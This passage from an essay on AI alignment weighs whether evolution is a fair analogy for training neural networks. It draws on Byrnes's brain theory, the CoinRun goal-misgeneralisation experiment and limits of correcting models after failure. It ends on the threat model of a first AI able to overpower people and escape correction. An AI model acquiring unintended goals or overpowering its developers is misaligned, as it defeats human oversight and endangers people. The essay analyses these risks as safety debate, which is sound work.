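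Pope and Belrose think the analogy between evolution and training compares the wrong things. Selection acts on genes, and genes cannot specify a brain connection by connection. The human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, according to Hledík and colleagues, while Hasson and colleagues put the number of adjustable synapses in the brain at more than 100 trillion. That is less than one bit for every 16,000 synapses. Gradient descent sets every weight directly. Pope therefore compares training with what a person learns in a lifetime. A modern adult learned to like ice cream by eating it as she grew up and enjoying it, so she is unlike an ancestral human encountering modern food for the first time.

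Belrose and Pope argue that the brain's reward system is better evidence about AI than evolution is. The reward system is cruder than gradient descent, since it cannot adjust each synapse separately, but it reliably leads most people to care about their families and friends. They infer that developers, with better tools, should be able to give AI systems good values.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a theory of the brain that supports part of this argument and challenges the rest. According to an essay in Asterisk, he thinks the brain has a *learning subsystem*, which starts out knowing little, and a mostly fixed *steering subsystem*, which supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Survival or reproduction could not have been the reward, because death comes too late for an animal to learn from it. Evolution instead produced many intermediate rewards,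 for things such as food, warmth, play and company.

Byrnes also suggests how fixed rewards can apply to things no ancestor knew about. He proposes circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, babies laugh when something seems slightly dangerous but they feel safe, as in peekaboo. A circuit that learns to predict this laughter can later respond to a joke. Humans may have hundreds or thousands of these circuits, each trained by its own signal.

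If Byrnes is right, Pope and Belrose are correct that evolution did not train human minds directly. It shaped the reward rules, which is closer to what developers do when they decide how to score a model. But human kindness would then depend on an elaborate set of innate signals that evolved over a very long time and that nobody has fully described. People's success in raising decent children would give little reason to expect similar success from training a model on a much simpler score. The ice cream example also still applies in a different form, because the pleasure of sweetness is one of the old reward rules, now operating in conditions it doesn't suit.

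The theory has some support. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in regions that Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem, as one would expect if natural selection had shaped those regions in the most detail. Even the fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which carry different teaching signals to different parts of its learning centre. But Asterisk describes the details of the theory as far from validated.

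Hasson and colleagues see a more general resemblance, describing both evolution and learning as blind fitting. Each makes many small adjustments towards whatever works, without any model of why it works, and people then mistake the result for elegant design. Evolution fits a fish to the deep sea and a lizard to the desert, and neither would survive in the other's habitat. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that such a process gives no assurance outside the conditions that shaped its product, but not their more specific prediction about what a network will want.

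The analogy between evolution and training matters less than it did when the argument began. In the early 2010s, evolution was almost the only example of an optimising process that had produced a general intelligence. Researchers can now train networks and see what they learn. The CoinRun experiment shows that a network can acquire a different goal from the intended one, and this evidence doesn't depend on any fact about evolution. The same is true of Betley's result and of OpenAI's later finding that a little more training could repair the fault. None of these experiments shows what would happen with a system much more capable than its developers, which is the case that most interests Yudkowsky and Soares.

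### Whether correction can replace understanding

Hasson and colleagues offer the best case for relying on correction alone. If training covers a wide enough range of situations, a network seldom has to go beyond its examples, so it hardly matters that it can't. Developers of language models have followed this strategy with great success. But it requires, among other things, a world with stable structure, dense sampling of that world, and the right objective. Betley's model was trained on a bad objective, and the CoinRun agents were trained on too narrow a range of examples.

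It is also hard to tell which new cases the examples cover. For the sine curve, 10 is clearly outside the range from −5 to 5. A request to a language model can't be checked against a range in this way, because every word in it may be familiar while the combination is new. Similarly, a hospital might have treated many pregnant patients and many asthmatic ones but never a pregnant asthmatic with pneumonia. To know whether a system's past record applies to a new case, people need to know which differences affect the system's behavior, which requires some understanding of how it works.

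Even a limited understanding of the mechanism can be enough to predict where a system's good record will stop being a guide. Someone who learned that CoinRun agents respond to the end of the level could predict their failure without knowing anything else about them. The doctors who spotted the asthma rule needed only that rule to see that more testing on the same hospital's records would never reveal the danger.

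Engineers already combine past experience with theory. A bridge builder relies on the record of earlier bridges, but also on a theory of forces that explains why a longer span needs a different design. With language models, companies have a long record of ordinary use and very little theory. They can extend the record by releasing a model to a few users first, watching for failures and retraining it, and they correct many faults this way. Courts and colleagues similarly deal with errors that evolution left in people.

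All of these methods correct faults only after a failure. Natural selection removed faults when their carriers died or left no offspring, and most of the species that have ever lived are extinct. A developer can accept thousands of small failures if each one improves the next version. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first AI system able to overpower people would face conditions that no safe test could reproduce, and that if it failed then, nobody would be able to correct it. Pope and Belrose doubt that training would produce a system inclined to overpower people. Past corrections cannot settle this disagreement, because none of them were made to a system capable of doing so.
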